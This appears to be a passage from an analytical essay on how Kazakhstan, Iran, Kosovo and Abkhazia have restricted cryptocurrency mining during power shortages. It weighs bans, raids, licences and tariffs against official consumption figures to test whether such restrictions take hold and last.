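Estecahandy describes the blackout as the culmination of months of overconsumption, and mining may well have helped to wear down the network. But the blackout is weak evidence against registered miners, because it happened on the second day of their complete cut-off. If suppliers obeyed the memo, those miners were using no power, though unregistered ones may still have been running. The blackout also shows that rationing is a limited safeguard, since a fault elsewhere on a shared grid can black out a region whose own operator has already disconnected its miners.

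Three weeks before the blackout, a rise in fuel prices set off the worst unrest in Kazakhstan's history as an independent state. At the start of January, the price of liquefied petroleum gas, which many drivers in the west of the country use, roughly doubled after the government lifted its price controls. Demonstrations spread from the oil town of Zhanaozen and became a wider revolt against the political elite, in which more than 230 people died. Mining did not cause the protests, but miners went offline when the government shut down the internet to contain the unrest. Some accounts confuse the unrest with the power shortages. Forkast's *Kazakhstan cuts off power for crypto mining amid blackouts*, for example, refers to "deadly street violence over the nation's energy shortages".

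The third premise, that the public suffers the shortage and blames the load, is therefore only half supported. People did suffer, in Almaty in July and across the south in January, but the blame came mainly from ministers. Bloomberg, CoinDesk and McGregor quote officials and miners, but not households, on who caused the shortages, and the one mass protest of that winter was about something else. Kazakhstan's government seems to have acted without much popular pressure against mining. This suggests that public anger may not be necessary to the argument, since a grid operator about to run out of power already has enough reason to act.

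### The raids

According to Estecahandy, Tokayev himself ordered the reduction in consumption after the blackout. In February, police and energy ministry officials spent five days shutting mining sites with a combined capacity of 202 MW. On 15 March, the Financial Monitoring Agency announced that 106 mining farms had closed. Owners had shut 55 of them voluntarily, and the authorities had forced the other 51 to stop because they ran on undeclared or stolen electricity. The agency reported 25 criminal investigations and set up a telephone line for tips about illegal mining.

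The agency said its inspections had cut the country's daily consumption by 600 megawatt-hours, the amount 25 MW of machines would use in a day. The sites closed in February alone could have used about 4,800 megawatt-hours a day, so perhaps most of the farms were already idle when the inspectors came.

The government raided the farms for political reasons as well as to save electricity. The agency publicly named politicians and businessmen with links to some of the farms, several of them close to the former president, Nursultan Nazarbayev. Tokayev's government blamed Nazarbayev's circle for the January violence and was trying to recover assets from them, and the raids served that campaign. Miners with such protectors had been able to take power that the grid couldn't spare, but they lost it when their protectors fell from favour.

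The fourth premise is that governments restrict the load for domestic reasons, and Kazakhstan fits it well. It acted because of a winter shortage, missing tax revenue and a struggle within the elite, and no foreign government seems to have demanded the cuts. The electricity Russia sold Kazakhstan to get through the winter was a commercial rescue, not pressure over mining. But the part politics played in the raids is a reason for caution, because a government may be slower to act when its friends own the machines.

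### A charge on each kilowatt-hour

In June 2021, before the shortages began, Kazakhstan's President Tokayev signed a law that taxed miners 1 tenge, then about a quarter of a US cent, for each kilowatt-hour they used from the start of 2022. Miners told CoinDesk that they welcomed the tax because it suggested the government intended to keep the industry.

They could also easily afford the charge. At the reference hashprice for that period, an older machine earned 27 cents per kilowatt-hour, so the charge took less than 1% of its revenue. The rate is now 2 tenge, or about 0.45 cents. Because mining earns much less than it did, that is about 8% of what the newer machine in the earlier comparison earned at the December 2026 hashprice, and 13% for the older one. The charge still does little to relieve the grid at peak hours, because it is the same at every hour. Miners who don't declare their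 machines don't pay it.

Tax revenue from mining has been disappointing. In October 2021 a government report predicted that mining could bring in $1.5 billion in taxes over five years, or $300 million a year. A month later Tokayev complained that Kazakhstan was second in the world for bitcoin mining and "we practically do not see financial returns". Miners paid 9.9 billion tenge in taxes for 2024 and 22.4 billion for 2025, according to official figures reported in *Сколько налогов заплатили майнеры в Казахстане за прошлый год* (Белоусова, 2026). The 2025 total is about $50 million at the September 2026 exchange rate, which is more than double the 2024 total but a sixth of the yearly amount in the forecast.

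### Licences and limits on buying power

In April 2023 a law on digital assets replaced the loose system of declarations with licences. JURIST's *How Kazakhstan’s New Digital Asset Law Could Pave the Way* (2023) explains that a licence lasts three years and comes in two classes, one for miners with their own data centre and one for those who keep their machines in somebody else's. The data centre must be outside residential areas, under the definition in Adilet's official English text of the law, *On digital assets in the Republic of Kazakhstan*. This rules out legal mining in flats like the one in Almaty where a student found two of the three bedrooms full of running machines.

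Miners also had to install automatic electricity meters, which let the state see how much power they used. From 2024 they had to sell at least half of their coins, and from 2025 three-quarters, on licensed exchanges in Kazakhstan's international financial centre, according to Morgan Lewis' *Kazakhstan introduces new regulation of digital assets* (2023). This rule let the state see what miners earned.

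The strictest limit in the bill that parliament's lower house adopted allowed miners to buy only surplus power, on a government-controlled market, as DigitalMoneyBox's *Crypto Miners in Kazakhstan to Buy Only Surplus Power* reported. Such a rule would make rationing automatic, because miners would bid for what other customers didn't need, and during a shortage nothing would be left. KEGOC wouldn't have to wait for an emergency to cut miners off, and a company planning a mining farm would know from the start that other customers would be supplied first.

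Together, the licence, the separate site and the meter deal with the weakness in the 2021 rationing, when KEGOC could not find many of the miners. They work only if miners choose to operate legally, and some still don't. Forbes.kz's report on how the industry was becoming legal, *От гаражей к дата-центрам* (August 2026), described licensed firms with thin margins still competing with a shadow sector.

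The government has since loosened the terms. In 2025 it dropped the compulsory sale of coins, let licensed miners run other businesses, and allowed them to use containers again. There were 76 licensed miners by September 2026. A deputy minister said then that they faced the same grid-connection requirements as any other wholesale customer, and that his ministry would study the tax breaks and privileges other countries offer miners.

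### Letting miners back in

Prime minister Olzhas Bektenov told his cabinet in September 2026 that Kazakhstan was among the ten largest countries for bitcoin mining in 2025. That is a fall from second place in August 2021, but the country does not appear to have shut miners out. The tax figures are not enough to determine how much power licensed miners now use. If the charge was already 2 tenge throughout 2025 and produced all of that year's revenue, the miners would have used 11.2 billion kilowatt-hours, an average load of almost 1,300 MW. At that rate, the true figure must be lower because the total includes corporate income tax, but it could be close to the load that the ministry estimated in 2021.

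On this evidence, the fifth premise fails for Kazakhstan, at least in the form the argument needs. The cuts took effect quickly where KEGOC could identify the miners, and they were permanent for Xive's southern farm. For the country as a whole, the closure lasted months, or little more than a year counting up to the law of April 2023. A developer who needed steady power in January 2022 would have had great difficulty getting it, but one who arrived in 2024 could have applied for a licence.

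In July 2026 the government went further and began trying to attract miners again, even though the country still has a power deficit. Tokayev signed a decree that lets oil and gas producers generate electricity on site from gas the state doesn't need and supply it to miners. Government of Kazakhstan's *President Signs Decree* presents the measure as a way to attract investment to the regions and use energy more efficiently. Euronews' *Kazakhstan wants crypto miners to use power* (2026) says it is also meant to reduce gas flaring, raise oil output and bring miners back. Miners in western Kazakhstan were already running on gas at extraction sites in 2021, off the public grid, and Xive signed a long-term deal that year to buy gas for a similar farm in the north. Because these mines don't use the public supply, a shortage on the grid is no reason to close them.

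The second measure does use the grid. On 18 July the government approved rules for what it calls strategic mining (Government of Kazakhstan, *Правила осуществления стратегического цифрового майнинга*, 2026). They set aside 300 MW from Ekibastuz GRES-1, the country's largest power station, in a town where the government also wants to put an AI campus. To qualify, a miner must own a data centre of at least 150 MW at a single address, so the quota has room for only two miners if each takes enough power to fill a site of the minimum size. Every machine must make at least 150 trillion guesses a second, which excludes the older model in the earlier comparison because it makes about 120 trillion.

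In return for a ten-year contract at or below the power station's regulated maximum price, the miner gives part of its coins to a state fund, which passes them on to a national cryptocurrency reserve. The monthly payment is

payment = 10% × (coins mined − cost of electricity − cost of delivering it),

with both costs converted into coins. Suppose a newer machine earns 5.9 cents per kilowatt-hour, as it did in early December 2026, and electricity and delivery cost 3 cents together. The state then gets 0.29 cents. If miners used the whole 300 MW all year, that would come to about $7.6 million, less than the $12 million or so that the ordinary 2-tenge charge would raise on the same electricity. The reserve already holds $700 million. If mining revenue fell to the cost of power, the payment would fall to nothing. As a price for scarce electricity, it is low.

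The rules also discourage the flexibility that makes mining tolerable on a tight grid. A commission can reduce a miner's allocation if the miner's monthly consumption differs from the agreed amount by 5% or more for reasons within the miner's control. In a 30-day month, 5% is 36 hours, so a miner that chose to switch off for an hour and a half every evening to help the grid through the peak would risk losing part of its allocation. Cuts imposed by the power companies don't count against the miner.

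Bektenov described the policy more cautiously in September. He said the priority had shifted from adding mining capacity to controlling the industry's power use and taxing it openly, according to *Газ и уголь будут использоваться для майнинга в Казахстане* (2026), a Forbes.kz report on the government's 65-point plan for digital assets. The new scheme may serve that aim if it moves mining into two or three very large sites that KEGOC can monitor. Nakispekova reported in *Kazakhstan Turns to Strategic Mining to Boost Crypto Reserves* (2026) that by mid-November the ministry in charge had approved the members of the commission that will allocate the 300 MW. KEGOC and the energy ministry both have seats on it.

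It is unclear whether these miners would keep their supply in the next shortage. The model contract gives them a right to uninterrupted electricity within their quota, but it also lets the power station limit or suspend supply where Kazakh law provides for it. The law would do so in a shortage if the authority to cut off miners that KEGOC gained in 2021 still applies to them.

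## Iran: seasonal bans and subsidised power

Iran licensed crypto mining nearly four years before Kazakhstan did, and since 2021 it has repeatedly ordered miners to switch off for months at a time. Most miners in Iran never had a licence. They use some of the cheapest electricity in the world, and the bans have not changed its price.

### Licences that few miners wanted

In August 2019 President Hassan Rouhani's cabinet recognised mining as an industry. Bitcoin Magazine's *State Document Reveals Details of Iran's Cryptocurrency Mining Regulations* describes the industry ministry's draft rules, which required one permit to set up a mining business and another to operate it. A farm had to be on industrial land and draw at least 30 kilowatts, as much as eleven of the older S19K Pro machines, so a household with one machine could not get a licence.

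Licensed miners also lost the subsidised tariff. As industrial customers, they had been paying less than 2 cents per kilowatt-hour. The new price was the average that Iran charged for exported electricity, which Hamed Salehi, an Iranian cryptocurrency researcher, put at 5 to 7 cents. There were also rumours of a seasonal price of about 5.5 cents for eight months and more than 17 cents for the four hottest, which would average over 9 cents for a farm that ran all year. By the summer of 2020, the government had cut the tariff for registered miners by 47%, according to the Middle East Institute.

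The higher tariff was not much of an obstacle in a boom. At the 2021 reference hashprice, the older machine earned 27 cents per kilowatt-hour, so its owner kept 21 cents after paying 6 for power, compared with 25 after paying 2. The rule on selling coins could cost miners more. Lob (2022) explains in *Iran and cryptocurrency* that since 2020 licensed miners have had to sell their coins to the central bank, which spends them on imports that sanctions make hard to pay for in dollars. Under the 2019 directive, the official exchange rate for these sales was below the market rate. If it were 20% below, the miner would lose 5.4 of the 27 cents, more than the 4 cents added by the higher tariff.

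Iran issued more than 1,000 mining licences (Finance Magnates, *Iran Issued Over 1,000 Licenses to Crypto Miners*), but in May 2021 the state power company, Tavanir, counted only 50 licensed centres (Sykes, 2021, *Blaming its energy usage, Iran bans crypto mining after widespread blackouts*). Many companies may have obtained the first permit and never built a farm. Salehi warned in 2019 that the rules would drive miners underground and lead many people to plug in a few machines at home.

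### The ban of 2021 and its successors

Unplanned blackouts hit Tehran and several other big cities in late May 2021, and consumers and businesses complained. The energy minister apologised. The next day, 26 May, Rouhani banned all mining until 22 September, as The New Arab's *Iran temporarily bans cryptocurrency mining after blackouts* reported. According to CoinDesk's *Iran Bans All Crypto Mining for the Summer* (2021), he said licensed miners were using 300 MW and unlicensed ones around 2,000 MW.

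The ban changed less than those figures suggest. Tavanir had announced the previous Saturday that licensed miners had already shut down voluntarily, according to Public Radio of Armenia's *Iran bans cryptocurrency mining for four months after blackouts*. The order therefore kept 300 MW of licensed mining from restarting and banned another 2,000 MW that was already illegal. Any further saving depended on finding the hidden machines. Sykes reported that the government was using spies to look for them in places from homes to mosques.

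More shutdowns followed in December 2021 and the next summer. CoinGeek's *Iran to cut power supply of legal block reward miners starting July* reported that all 118 registered mining centres had to disconnect because Tavanir expected demand to exceed 63,000 MW. Every such order makes a licence worth less, because licensed miners lose their mining income while unlicensed miners who escape detection keep earning. The 2021 ban stopped legal mining for 119 days, about a third of a year.

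The authorities raised the penalties for mining without a licence. At one point Tavanir began billing offenders at four times the export price and cutting off their subsidised electricity, gas and liquid fuel for three months, according to Digital Money Box's *Iranian Power Utility Tavanir Vows Severe Measures Against Unlicensed Crypto Miners*. By March 2025 owners could lose their machines and be fined up to three times the machines' value, Iran International's *Iran says 240,000 cryptocurrency mining rigs seized in crackdown* reported.

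Tavanir also pays informers. Protos' *Iran is offering $20 bounty to snitch on illegal crypto miners* puts the reward at one million toman, or $23, per machine, though at the exchange rate in other reports it is nearer $12. Even at the record-low hashprice of December 2026, an older machine earns that much in five to ten days.

Police seized about 240,000 machines in the three years to March 2025, or 80,000 a year, and Tavanir estimated that 700,000 illegal ones were still running. On those numbers, a machine has roughly a one in nine chance of being seized each year. Confiscation alone would cost the average owner 11% of the machine's value annually, and the maximum fine would raise this to about 46%. A miner who expects to recover the price of a machine within a year can accept even the higher loss, but it is too much for one who needs three years.

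### Checking the official figures

Officials usually give both a number of machines and the power they use, so dividing one by the other is a simple check.

| Official claim | Machines | Load | Power per machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seized in three years, to March 2025 | 240,000 | 800 MW | 3.3 kW |
| Running nationwide, according to Tehran's distributor | 427,000 | 1,400 MW | 3.3 kW |
| Illegal and still running, March 2025 | 700,000 | 2,000 MW | 2.9 kW |
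| Idle during the internet outage of June 2025 | 900,000 | 2,400 MW | 2.7 kW |
| Seized in Tehran province | 1,465 | 3.36 MW | 2.3 kW |

These results are all physically possible. A machine typically draws 2 to 3.5 kilowatts, according to Hadi Sefidmou, who heads Iran's mining oversight programme and was quoted in Iran International's *Crypto mining accounts for up to 20% of Iran’s power shortage* (2025). One claim from February 2025 does not fit this range. IntelliNews' *Iran seizes 240,000 illegal crypto miners as power theft concerns mount* (2025) reported that three times as many machines as the police had seized were still active and that illegal mining might be using up to 3,000 MW. At 3,000 MW, each machine would draw 4.2 kilowatts.

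A plausible ratio is weak support for the totals, however, because an official can get one by guessing the number of machines and multiplying by a typical draw. The Tehran seizures reported in WANA's *Iran ranks fourth in global cryptocurrency mining* are the most likely to rest on an actual count. If machines elsewhere drew as much power as those, the 240,000 that police seized would have drawn 550 MW rather than 800 MW, and the 427,000 about 980 MW rather than 1,400 MW. Officials also put unlicensed mining at 2,000 MW in May 2021, March 2025 and July 2025, although police had removed 240,000 machines in the meantime. Miners may have replaced every machine they lost, but the unchanged round figure looks more like a guess than a measurement.

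In July 2025 Mohammad Allahdad, a deputy director of Tavanir, said these 2,000 MW were around 5% of total consumption. Tavanir's chief executive put demand above 70,000 MW, which makes the share less than 3%. Allahdad's figure would be correct if he meant average consumption over the year and that average was 40,000 MW, which is possible on a grid with such a high summer peak. But the blackouts come at the peak, when the share is less than 3%.

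Outside estimates of Iranian mining are much lower than Rouhani's 2021 total of 2,300 MW. Lob cites a 2021 study that put Iran's share of Bitcoin mining at 4.5% and the energy needed for it at about 10 million barrels of oil a year. A barrel holds roughly 1.7 megawatt-hours of heat, and an oil-fired power station turns perhaps 35% to 40% of that into electricity, so the study implies an average load of about 700 to 800 MW.

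The gap is wider for 2025. Philpot (2026), in *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update*, estimated Iran's computing power in mid-2025 at 7 million TH/s. Machines using 30 joules per terahash would draw 210 MW to produce that, and even at 100 joules, which only very old machines use, they would draw 700 MW. To reach 2,000 MW, the average machine would have to use 286 joules per terahash, twelve times as much as an S19K Pro. Philpot's estimate also conflicts with the Tehran distributor's claim that Iran is the world's fourth-largest mining country, since Paraguay had five times as much computing power.

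Philpot could be missing a lot of mining. According to Hashrate Index's *Top 10 Bitcoin Mining Countries of 2026* (2026), these country estimates combine data from mining pools, machine sales and firmware. Someone who buys a smuggled machine second-hand and disguises its location might not appear in any of this data. The estimates also leave out machines that mine currencies other than Bitcoin. The real load in 2025 was probably well above 210 MW, but nobody has shown that it was 2,000 MW.

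### The internet outage of June 2025

Mining machines stop working when they lose their internet connection, but appliances such as refrigerators keep running. Researchers can therefore use a national internet outage as a natural experiment, because the drop in electricity use should reveal even mining that inspectors have never found.

Iran had such an outage in June 2025, when the authorities restricted the internet during a 12-day war with Israel. Tavanir said national consumption fell by 2,400 MW and attributed this to more than 900,000 illegal machines going idle.

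But the war may also have reduced other electricity use. Factories and offices close when a city is under attack, and some residents leave. The outage also stopped ordinary work. When another disruption followed soon afterwards, Iran's association of internet businesses estimated losses of more than $1.5 million an hour, according to Iran International. A drop of 2,400 MW is about 3.4% of a 70,000 MW load, so closed workplaces or a few cooler days could explain much of it.

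Some miners may also have stayed online. The Internet Society found that many Iranian networks remained visible in global routing data during the June shutdown, although outsiders could not reach the services inside them. Accounts linked to officials kept working through the later disruption. The fall in demand would not include the machines of any miners who had that kind of access and kept mining.

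Hourly data could separate these explanations. Miners use as much power at night as during the day, whereas offices and most workshops use less at night. If demand had fallen equally by night and by day, and had risen again within hours of the connection's return, mining would be the best explanation. Tavanir gave only a single figure, without a time of day or a baseline, so it is best read as a rough upper limit on the mining that went offline.

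A longer outage came in 2026. New Lines Magazine's *Iran’s Internet Blackout Was Decades in the Making* reported that Iranians began reconnecting in early June after 88 days. Philpot estimated that Iran's computing power fell from about 9 million TH/s to 2 million over roughly the same months. He attributes the fall to American and Israeli strikes in late February, which damaged energy infrastructure and led to emergency power cuts. The internet blackout could also have caused much of it, and a low hashprice was pushing old machines offline everywhere. At 30 joules per terahash, a fall of 7 million TH/s reduces power use by 210 MW, less than a tenth of what Tavanir claimed for 2025.

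By 7 June 2026 the deputy energy minister was again complaining about illegal mining (Combs, 2026, *Illegal crypto mining burdening electricity grid, Iranian authorities warn*). Either the miners had resumed as soon as internet access was restored, or officials had gone back to blaming them.

### Why Iran runs short of electricity

Even by official figures, mining accounted for a small part of Iran's power deficit in 2025. Ali Nikbakht, who chairs the power plants' trade association, forecast a deficit of 25,000 MW, a third of national consumption. Removing 2,000 MW of mining would close 8% of that gap. Allahdad said mining caused 15% to 20% of the deficit. With 2,000 MW of mining, that would be right only if the deficit were 10,000 to 13,000 MW.

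Nikbakht's forecast implies demand of about 75,000 MW and a usable supply of 50,000 MW. But Iran has more than 94,500 MW of power stations, according to IntelliNews, so more than 44,000 MW, over twenty times the official mining load, would be unavailable when the country needed it.

Drought accounts for some of the missing capacity. Rouhani named it as the main cause of the 2021 blackouts, because the hydroelectric plants had too little water. In winter, fuel shortages are the more pressing problem. Writing for an opposition outlet, Miller (2026) reported in *Iran Resumes Power Cuts as Energy Crisis Threatens More Than One Million* that a gas shortage would bring back scheduled power cuts on 1 December 2026. The strikes of February 2026 also caused damage that no energy policy would have prevented.

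Sanctions have kept out foreign companies that might have invested in the grid. Middle East Forum's *Will Bitcoin Mining Bring Iran Down?* argues that mismanagement and corruption have done far more harm than sanctions, which have many loopholes. The Forum is an American think tank hostile to Iran's government, but Tavanir's own figures also suggest a domestic cause. Tavanir estimates that customers pay a tenth of what their electricity costs to produce. That leaves little money for new plants or repairs and gives people almost no reason to use less. Since the 1979 revolution, generating capacity has grown 13-fold and consumption 23-fold.

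Mining still makes the shortage worse. A 2,000 MW load running all year would use 17.5 billion kilowatt-hours, and much of the gas burned to supply it could otherwise be saved for winter. At an export price of 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, that electricity would be worth about $1 billion. But low subsidised prices attract miners and also lead everyone else to waste power, so the government's pricing is at fault too.

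### Miners with protection

Iranian critics say inspectors cannot reach the biggest miners because the state owns them. They mainly mean the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a military force with large business interests, and its volunteer militia, the Basij. IranWire, an exile news site, reported that the 2025 budget bill exempted all Guard bases and many Basij centres from paying for electricity and gas, which would let miners there use power for free.

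The exemption gives these bodies an opportunity to mine, but it isn't evidence that they do. IranWire's main evidence is an argument from an unnamed activist in the mining business, who said that ordinary people and private companies could not get enough electricity to run and cool 700,000 machines. This argument is weak because the machines could have many owners, and one machine uses about as much power as a couple of oil heaters. It also assumes that the official total of 700,000 is correct, though IranWire, in the same article, distrusts what officials say about the crisis.

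Other evidence shows that the Guards use cryptocurrency. IranWire cites Associated Press reporting that the US Treasury and Israeli intelligence have acted against Bitcoin wallets linked to Guard operations, but the coins in those wallets may have been bought or received as payment rather than mined. Philpot calls Iranian mining a "state-linked" industry that served to get around sanctions, but doesn't estimate how much of it the state controls. Some protected mining is likely, given the free power and the value of the coins. Its scale is unknown, and claims that it explains most of the 2,000 MW have no good support.

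Sanctions complicate the fourth premise, that governments restrict the load for domestic reasons. Iran's bans were domestic decisions, and no other state seems to have asked for them. But sanctions made mining more attractive to Iran's government, because coins can pay for imports when banks won't handle the payments. A country under sanctions may therefore tolerate an energy-intensive kind of computing for longer than its power shortages would lead one to expect.

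### A ban that leaves the subsidy in place

The fifth premise, that the restriction takes hold and lasts, fails for most of the mining in Iran. The bans worked only on the licensed centres, which used perhaps an eighth of the mining power on Rouhani's figures, and only for a season. They did not change the incentive for unlicensed miners. Each seizure also left a little more power for other machines, priced at a tenth of what it cost to supply. ForkLog's *Nearly 400,000 Illegal ASIC Miners Discovered in Iran* reported that over 95% of the country's machines had no licence, compared with the 85% that Rouhani gave in 2021. If both figures are roughly right, the legal share of mining fell over four years of enforcement.

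An AI data centre would probably be too large to hide, so it would be treated like the licensed farms, which lost their supply in both summer and winter. Iran may therefore shut out the computing sites its authorities can find for part of each year, while hidden sites can operate all year.

The largest fall in Iranian mining came in 2026, after the strikes and during the internet blackout. A refuge counts as closed if its power is too unreliable for mining. But this case doesn't support the argument that refuges close themselves, because a war caused the fall and the attackers weren't trying to stop the mining.

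Charging every customer the full cost of electricity would remove the miners' advantage without any need to find them, but it would raise prices tenfold. IranWire reported that electricity bills rose 38% between October 2024 and the spring of 2025, which would take a customer from paying 10% of the cost to about 14%. Kazakhstan's unrest of January 2022 began when the price of one fuel doubled, and the risk of similar unrest is probably why Iran's government prefers raids.

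Iran is now preparing tougher penalties. On 2 December 2026 parliament approved the first article of a bill on the unauthorised use of electricity, gas and other fuels for mining, the Russian news agency Prime reported in *В Иране признали незаконным майнинг криптовалюты без разрешения властей* (2026). Offenders would lose their equipment and pay two to four times the value of the energy they used, and repeat offenders could go to prison. Osman Salari, a member of parliament, said that mining equipment uses as much electricity in an hour as 440 homes in Tehran. Officials had earlier used the 440-home figure for producing a whole bitcoin, and Sefidmou had specified that it referred to old machines and a year of household use.

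Confiscation and prison may frighten some miners, but the payment could be small if the courts value the energy at the subsidised tariff. A miner who pays four times the bill would then still pay less than half of what the electricity cost to produce.

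## Kosovo and Abkhazia: bans where electricity is barely paid for

When Kosovo's government banned mining in January 2022, households in the Serb-majority north had paid nothing for electricity since 1999. Abkhazia had imposed a ban a year earlier, when its tariff was half a US cent per kilowatt-hour and most residents didn't pay it. Both bans came during winter power shortages. They test the third, fourth and fifth premises: that the public blames the load, that the government restricts it for domestic reasons, and that the restriction lasts.

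### The winter emergency in Kosovo

Kosovo has 1.8 million people and generates more than 90% of its own electricity at two old coal-fired power stations, Kosova A and Kosova B. In December 2021 both units of Kosova B were out of service. That left 390 MW from Kosova A, plus a little renewable power, to meet a peak demand of 1,200 MW, according to Balkan Green Energy News' *Rizvanolli* (2021). The breakdown also left Pristina, the capital, without heating for a night. The economy minister, Artane Rizvanolli, told parliament that about 80% of electricity consumers were households, and that they were using much more power as the weather turned cold, according to a summary by the UN mission in Kosovo (UNMIK, 2021).

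Kosovo imported more than 40% of the electricity it used, Bytyci (2022) reported in *Kosovo bans cryptocurrency mining to save electricity*, and European energy prices were soaring. In the week before Christmas, the distribution company, KEDS, began cutting off districts in turn for two hours at a time. On 24 December the government declared a 60-day emergency, which let it limit supply to consumers and impose duties on energy companies. The Assembly, Kosovo's parliament, had seven days to consider the decision and could reject it, according to Periskopi's *What is provided with the Government's decision to declare emergency energy supply* (2021). The Assembly approved the emergency on 29 December.

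By then people were protesting outside KEDS's building. The company had announced two-hour outages, but some customers complained of outages of up to 20 hours. Prishtina Insight's *Kosovars Protest Against Electricity Cuts, Demand Sackings* reports that the protesters wanted Rizvanolli to resign and KEDS to return to Kosovo's ownership. One of their slogans was "I don't pay for electricity for the North". None of the reported slogans mentioned mining. The public suffered from the shortage and was angry about it, as the third premise requires, but it blamed a company, a minister and the unpaid bills of the north.

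Rizvanolli announced the mining ban on 4 January 2022. The proposal came from a technical committee that the government had set up for the emergency and that had met only twice, bne IntelliNews (2022) reported.

### Why miners gathered in the north

Kosovo declared independence from Serbia in 2008, but most people in its four northern municipalities are Serbs who don't recognise the new state. They don't pay their electricity bills, which Pristina put at some €12 million a year, according to RFE/RL's *Used To Free Electricity, Kosovo's Bitcoin Miners Are Now Facing Difficult Times* (2022). Between 2012 and 2017, customers in the rest of Kosovo were charged €40 million for electricity used in the north. A Pristina court annulled the decision to charge them in October 2021, two months before the protesters took up the same complaint.

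A miner whom RFE/RL calls Dragan had kept his machines on the balcony of his flat in North Mitrovica for four years and made up to €2,000 a month. "We don't pay for electricity here," he said, "so why not produce". He said an investment of €3,000 to €4,000 brought in about €300 a month and paid for itself in roughly a year. Other people in the north rented out attics, basements, garages and whole houses to miners, according to Prishtina Insight's *Kosovo's Energy Crisis Halts Cryptocurrency Production* (2022).

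Mining was also profitable for people who paid for their electricity. One miner told Bytyci that he ran 40 graphics cards, paid about €170 a month for power and made a profit of about €2,400. If his electricity bill had been ten times as high, he would still have made about €870. Free power made mining more profitable in the north, but charging the normal tariff there would probably not have ended it in 2022.

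### How little power the seized machines used

By 12 January police had announced seizing nearly 430 machines. They took 272 of them on 8 January in a joint operation with customs officers in Leposavic, one of the four northern municipalities. In a post the same day, the finance minister, Hekuran Murati, wrote that "this equipment" would use about 300,000 kilowatt-hours a month if it ran nonstop, as much as 500 homes use (quoted in Prishtina Insight, 2022).

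That is an average load of 0.4 MW. If Murati meant the Leposavic machines, each drew about 1.5 kilowatts, a plausible figure for older models, and all 430 would have drawn about 0.65 MW. If each had drawn 3.3 kilowatts, like the machines Iran says it seized, the total would have been 1.4 MW. Kosovo's peak demand was 1,200 MW, so the seized machines accounted for 0.05% to 0.12% of it. The plants still running could have fallen 800 MW short of that peak.

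Police didn't find every machine, but the €12 million estimate gives a rough idea of how much mining the north could have had. If Pristina valued the unpaid power at 6 cents per kilowatt-hour (an assumption), the north was using about 200 million kilowatt-hours a year, or 23 MW on average, including all heating, lighting and cooking. The estimate may be older than the mining boom, and consumption would have been higher in winter. Even so, ending all mining in the north would probably have closed only a few per cent of the gap.

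Mining therefore used too little electricity to justify the ban as a way to prevent blackouts. Fairness was a better argument for it. At the import prices Murati gave, the electricity for the seized machines would cost €60,000 to €120,000 a month, and taxpayers were covering it while families had no power. One supporter, quoted in TRT World's *Kosovo just banned crypto mining. Why?* (2022), asked how a government could cut off households and let mining continue, whether or not the miners paid their bills. A critic called the ban a "silly PR stunt". The savings were small compared with the emergency budget, of which an opposition politician later said €90 million was still unspent.

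The ban may have stopped more machines than police seized. Dragan told RFE/RL that he was giving up mining because of the ban, which put equipment he valued at €20,000 to €30,000 at risk. But sellers were still advertising new machines online the day after the announcement, including one lot of 100. The Leposavic raid at least shows that the government could enforce the ban in a place it only partly controlled.

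### How the ban lapsed and returned

Lawyers doubted from the start that the ban was legal. Kosovo had no law on cryptocurrency, and a bill drafted in October 2021 was still waiting for a vote. The emergency powers allowed the government to limit electricity supplies, but it was less clear that they allowed police to confiscate machines whose owners had paid about 29.5% in customs duty and VAT. A month before the ban, the tax administration had asked people to declare and pay tax on their cryptocurrency income. Some critics thought the government should instead have enforced the existing law against using electricity illegally. That law would have applied to Dragan, but not to the miner with the €170 bill.

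The ban was an emergency measure, so it could last only as long as the emergency. *Kosovo adopts emergency measures to secure electricity supply* (Balkan Green Energy News, 2022) reports that the Assembly extended the first 60-day emergency by a month, which takes it to late March 2022. On 1 August the government approved a second emergency because of rising import prices. *The government approves emergency measures in energy supply* (Kosovo's Ministry of Economy, 2022) lists a ban on using electricity for mining among the measures. The Assembly passed the second emergency with 61 votes out of 120. It could run for at most 180 days, so it must have ended by early February 2023.

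Power cuts returned on 15 August, less than two weeks after that vote. ANSA's *Kosovo* (2022) reported that customers got six hours of electricity followed by two hours without, until help from neighbouring Albania ended the cuts. Mining was already banned, so another ban would not have helped.

Kosovo finally passed a cryptocurrency law in October 2024, and it took effect that December. Article 7 of the Assembly of the Republic of Kosovo's *Law No. 08/L-295 on Crypto-Assets* (2024) allows mining if miners either buy their electricity on the liberalised market, where prices are not regulated, or generate it themselves from renewable sources. Miners also need a licence, and an individual who operates without one faces a fine of €500 to €1,500. At the income Dragan described, one machine would have earned that much in two to five months.

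Unlike the ban, this rule deals directly with the subsidy. Even in the boom, the older machine in the earlier comparison earned 27 US cents per kilowatt-hour, so it would have lost money over most of Murati's import price range of 20 to 40 euro cents. Mining earns far less now, so a miner would need unusually cheap market power to profit. But the rule works only where someone meters and bills the electricity. If northern households still get theirs free, the rule makes mining there illegal without making it unprofitable.

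### Abkhazia's bans and reversals

Abkhazia has restricted mining for much longer than Kosovo, and has changed its mind more often.

| Year | What the authorities did | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Banned large mining farms | Farms connected to the grid illegally |
| 2018 | Banned mining temporarily and cut off 15 farms | Mining became legal again, with permits |
| 2020–21 | Banned all mining during a winter shortage | Many farm owners sold their machines to households |
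| 2022 | Approved special tariffs for miners, despite the ban | Electricity use reached a record |
| 2024 | Debated a complete ban | A lawmaker killed a colleague, and the bill stalled |
| 2026 | Banned the import and use of machines until the end of the year | Police were still finding machines in November |

The 15 farms cut off in the 2018 ban had been using as much electricity as the whole Sukhumi region, according to JAMnews, a Caucasus news site. JAMnews expected the ban to last "for a very long time". By early 2021, the authorities had suspended a permit system for mining companies because of the energy crisis, according to IWPR's *Cryptocurrency Threatens Abkhazia's Energy Access*. The rules were so unclear that a local journalist had described mining as officially banned in November 2020, while noting that nobody had banned importing mining machines.

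Importers took advantage of this. Tengiz Djopua, a former customs official, wrote that 64,632 mining machines had entered Abkhazia since 2016, 43,414 of them in the first nine months of 2020 (Accentnews.ge, *Russia Is Not Only Trying by Every Means to Seize Abkhazia's Energy*, 2020). Running them all at 1.5 kilowatts each would take 97 MW. The customs committee confirmed only that equipment worth more than 80 million roubles, about $1.1 million, had arrived in 2019 and the first half of 2020. That is very little for so many machines, unless most of them were old or the importers understated their value.

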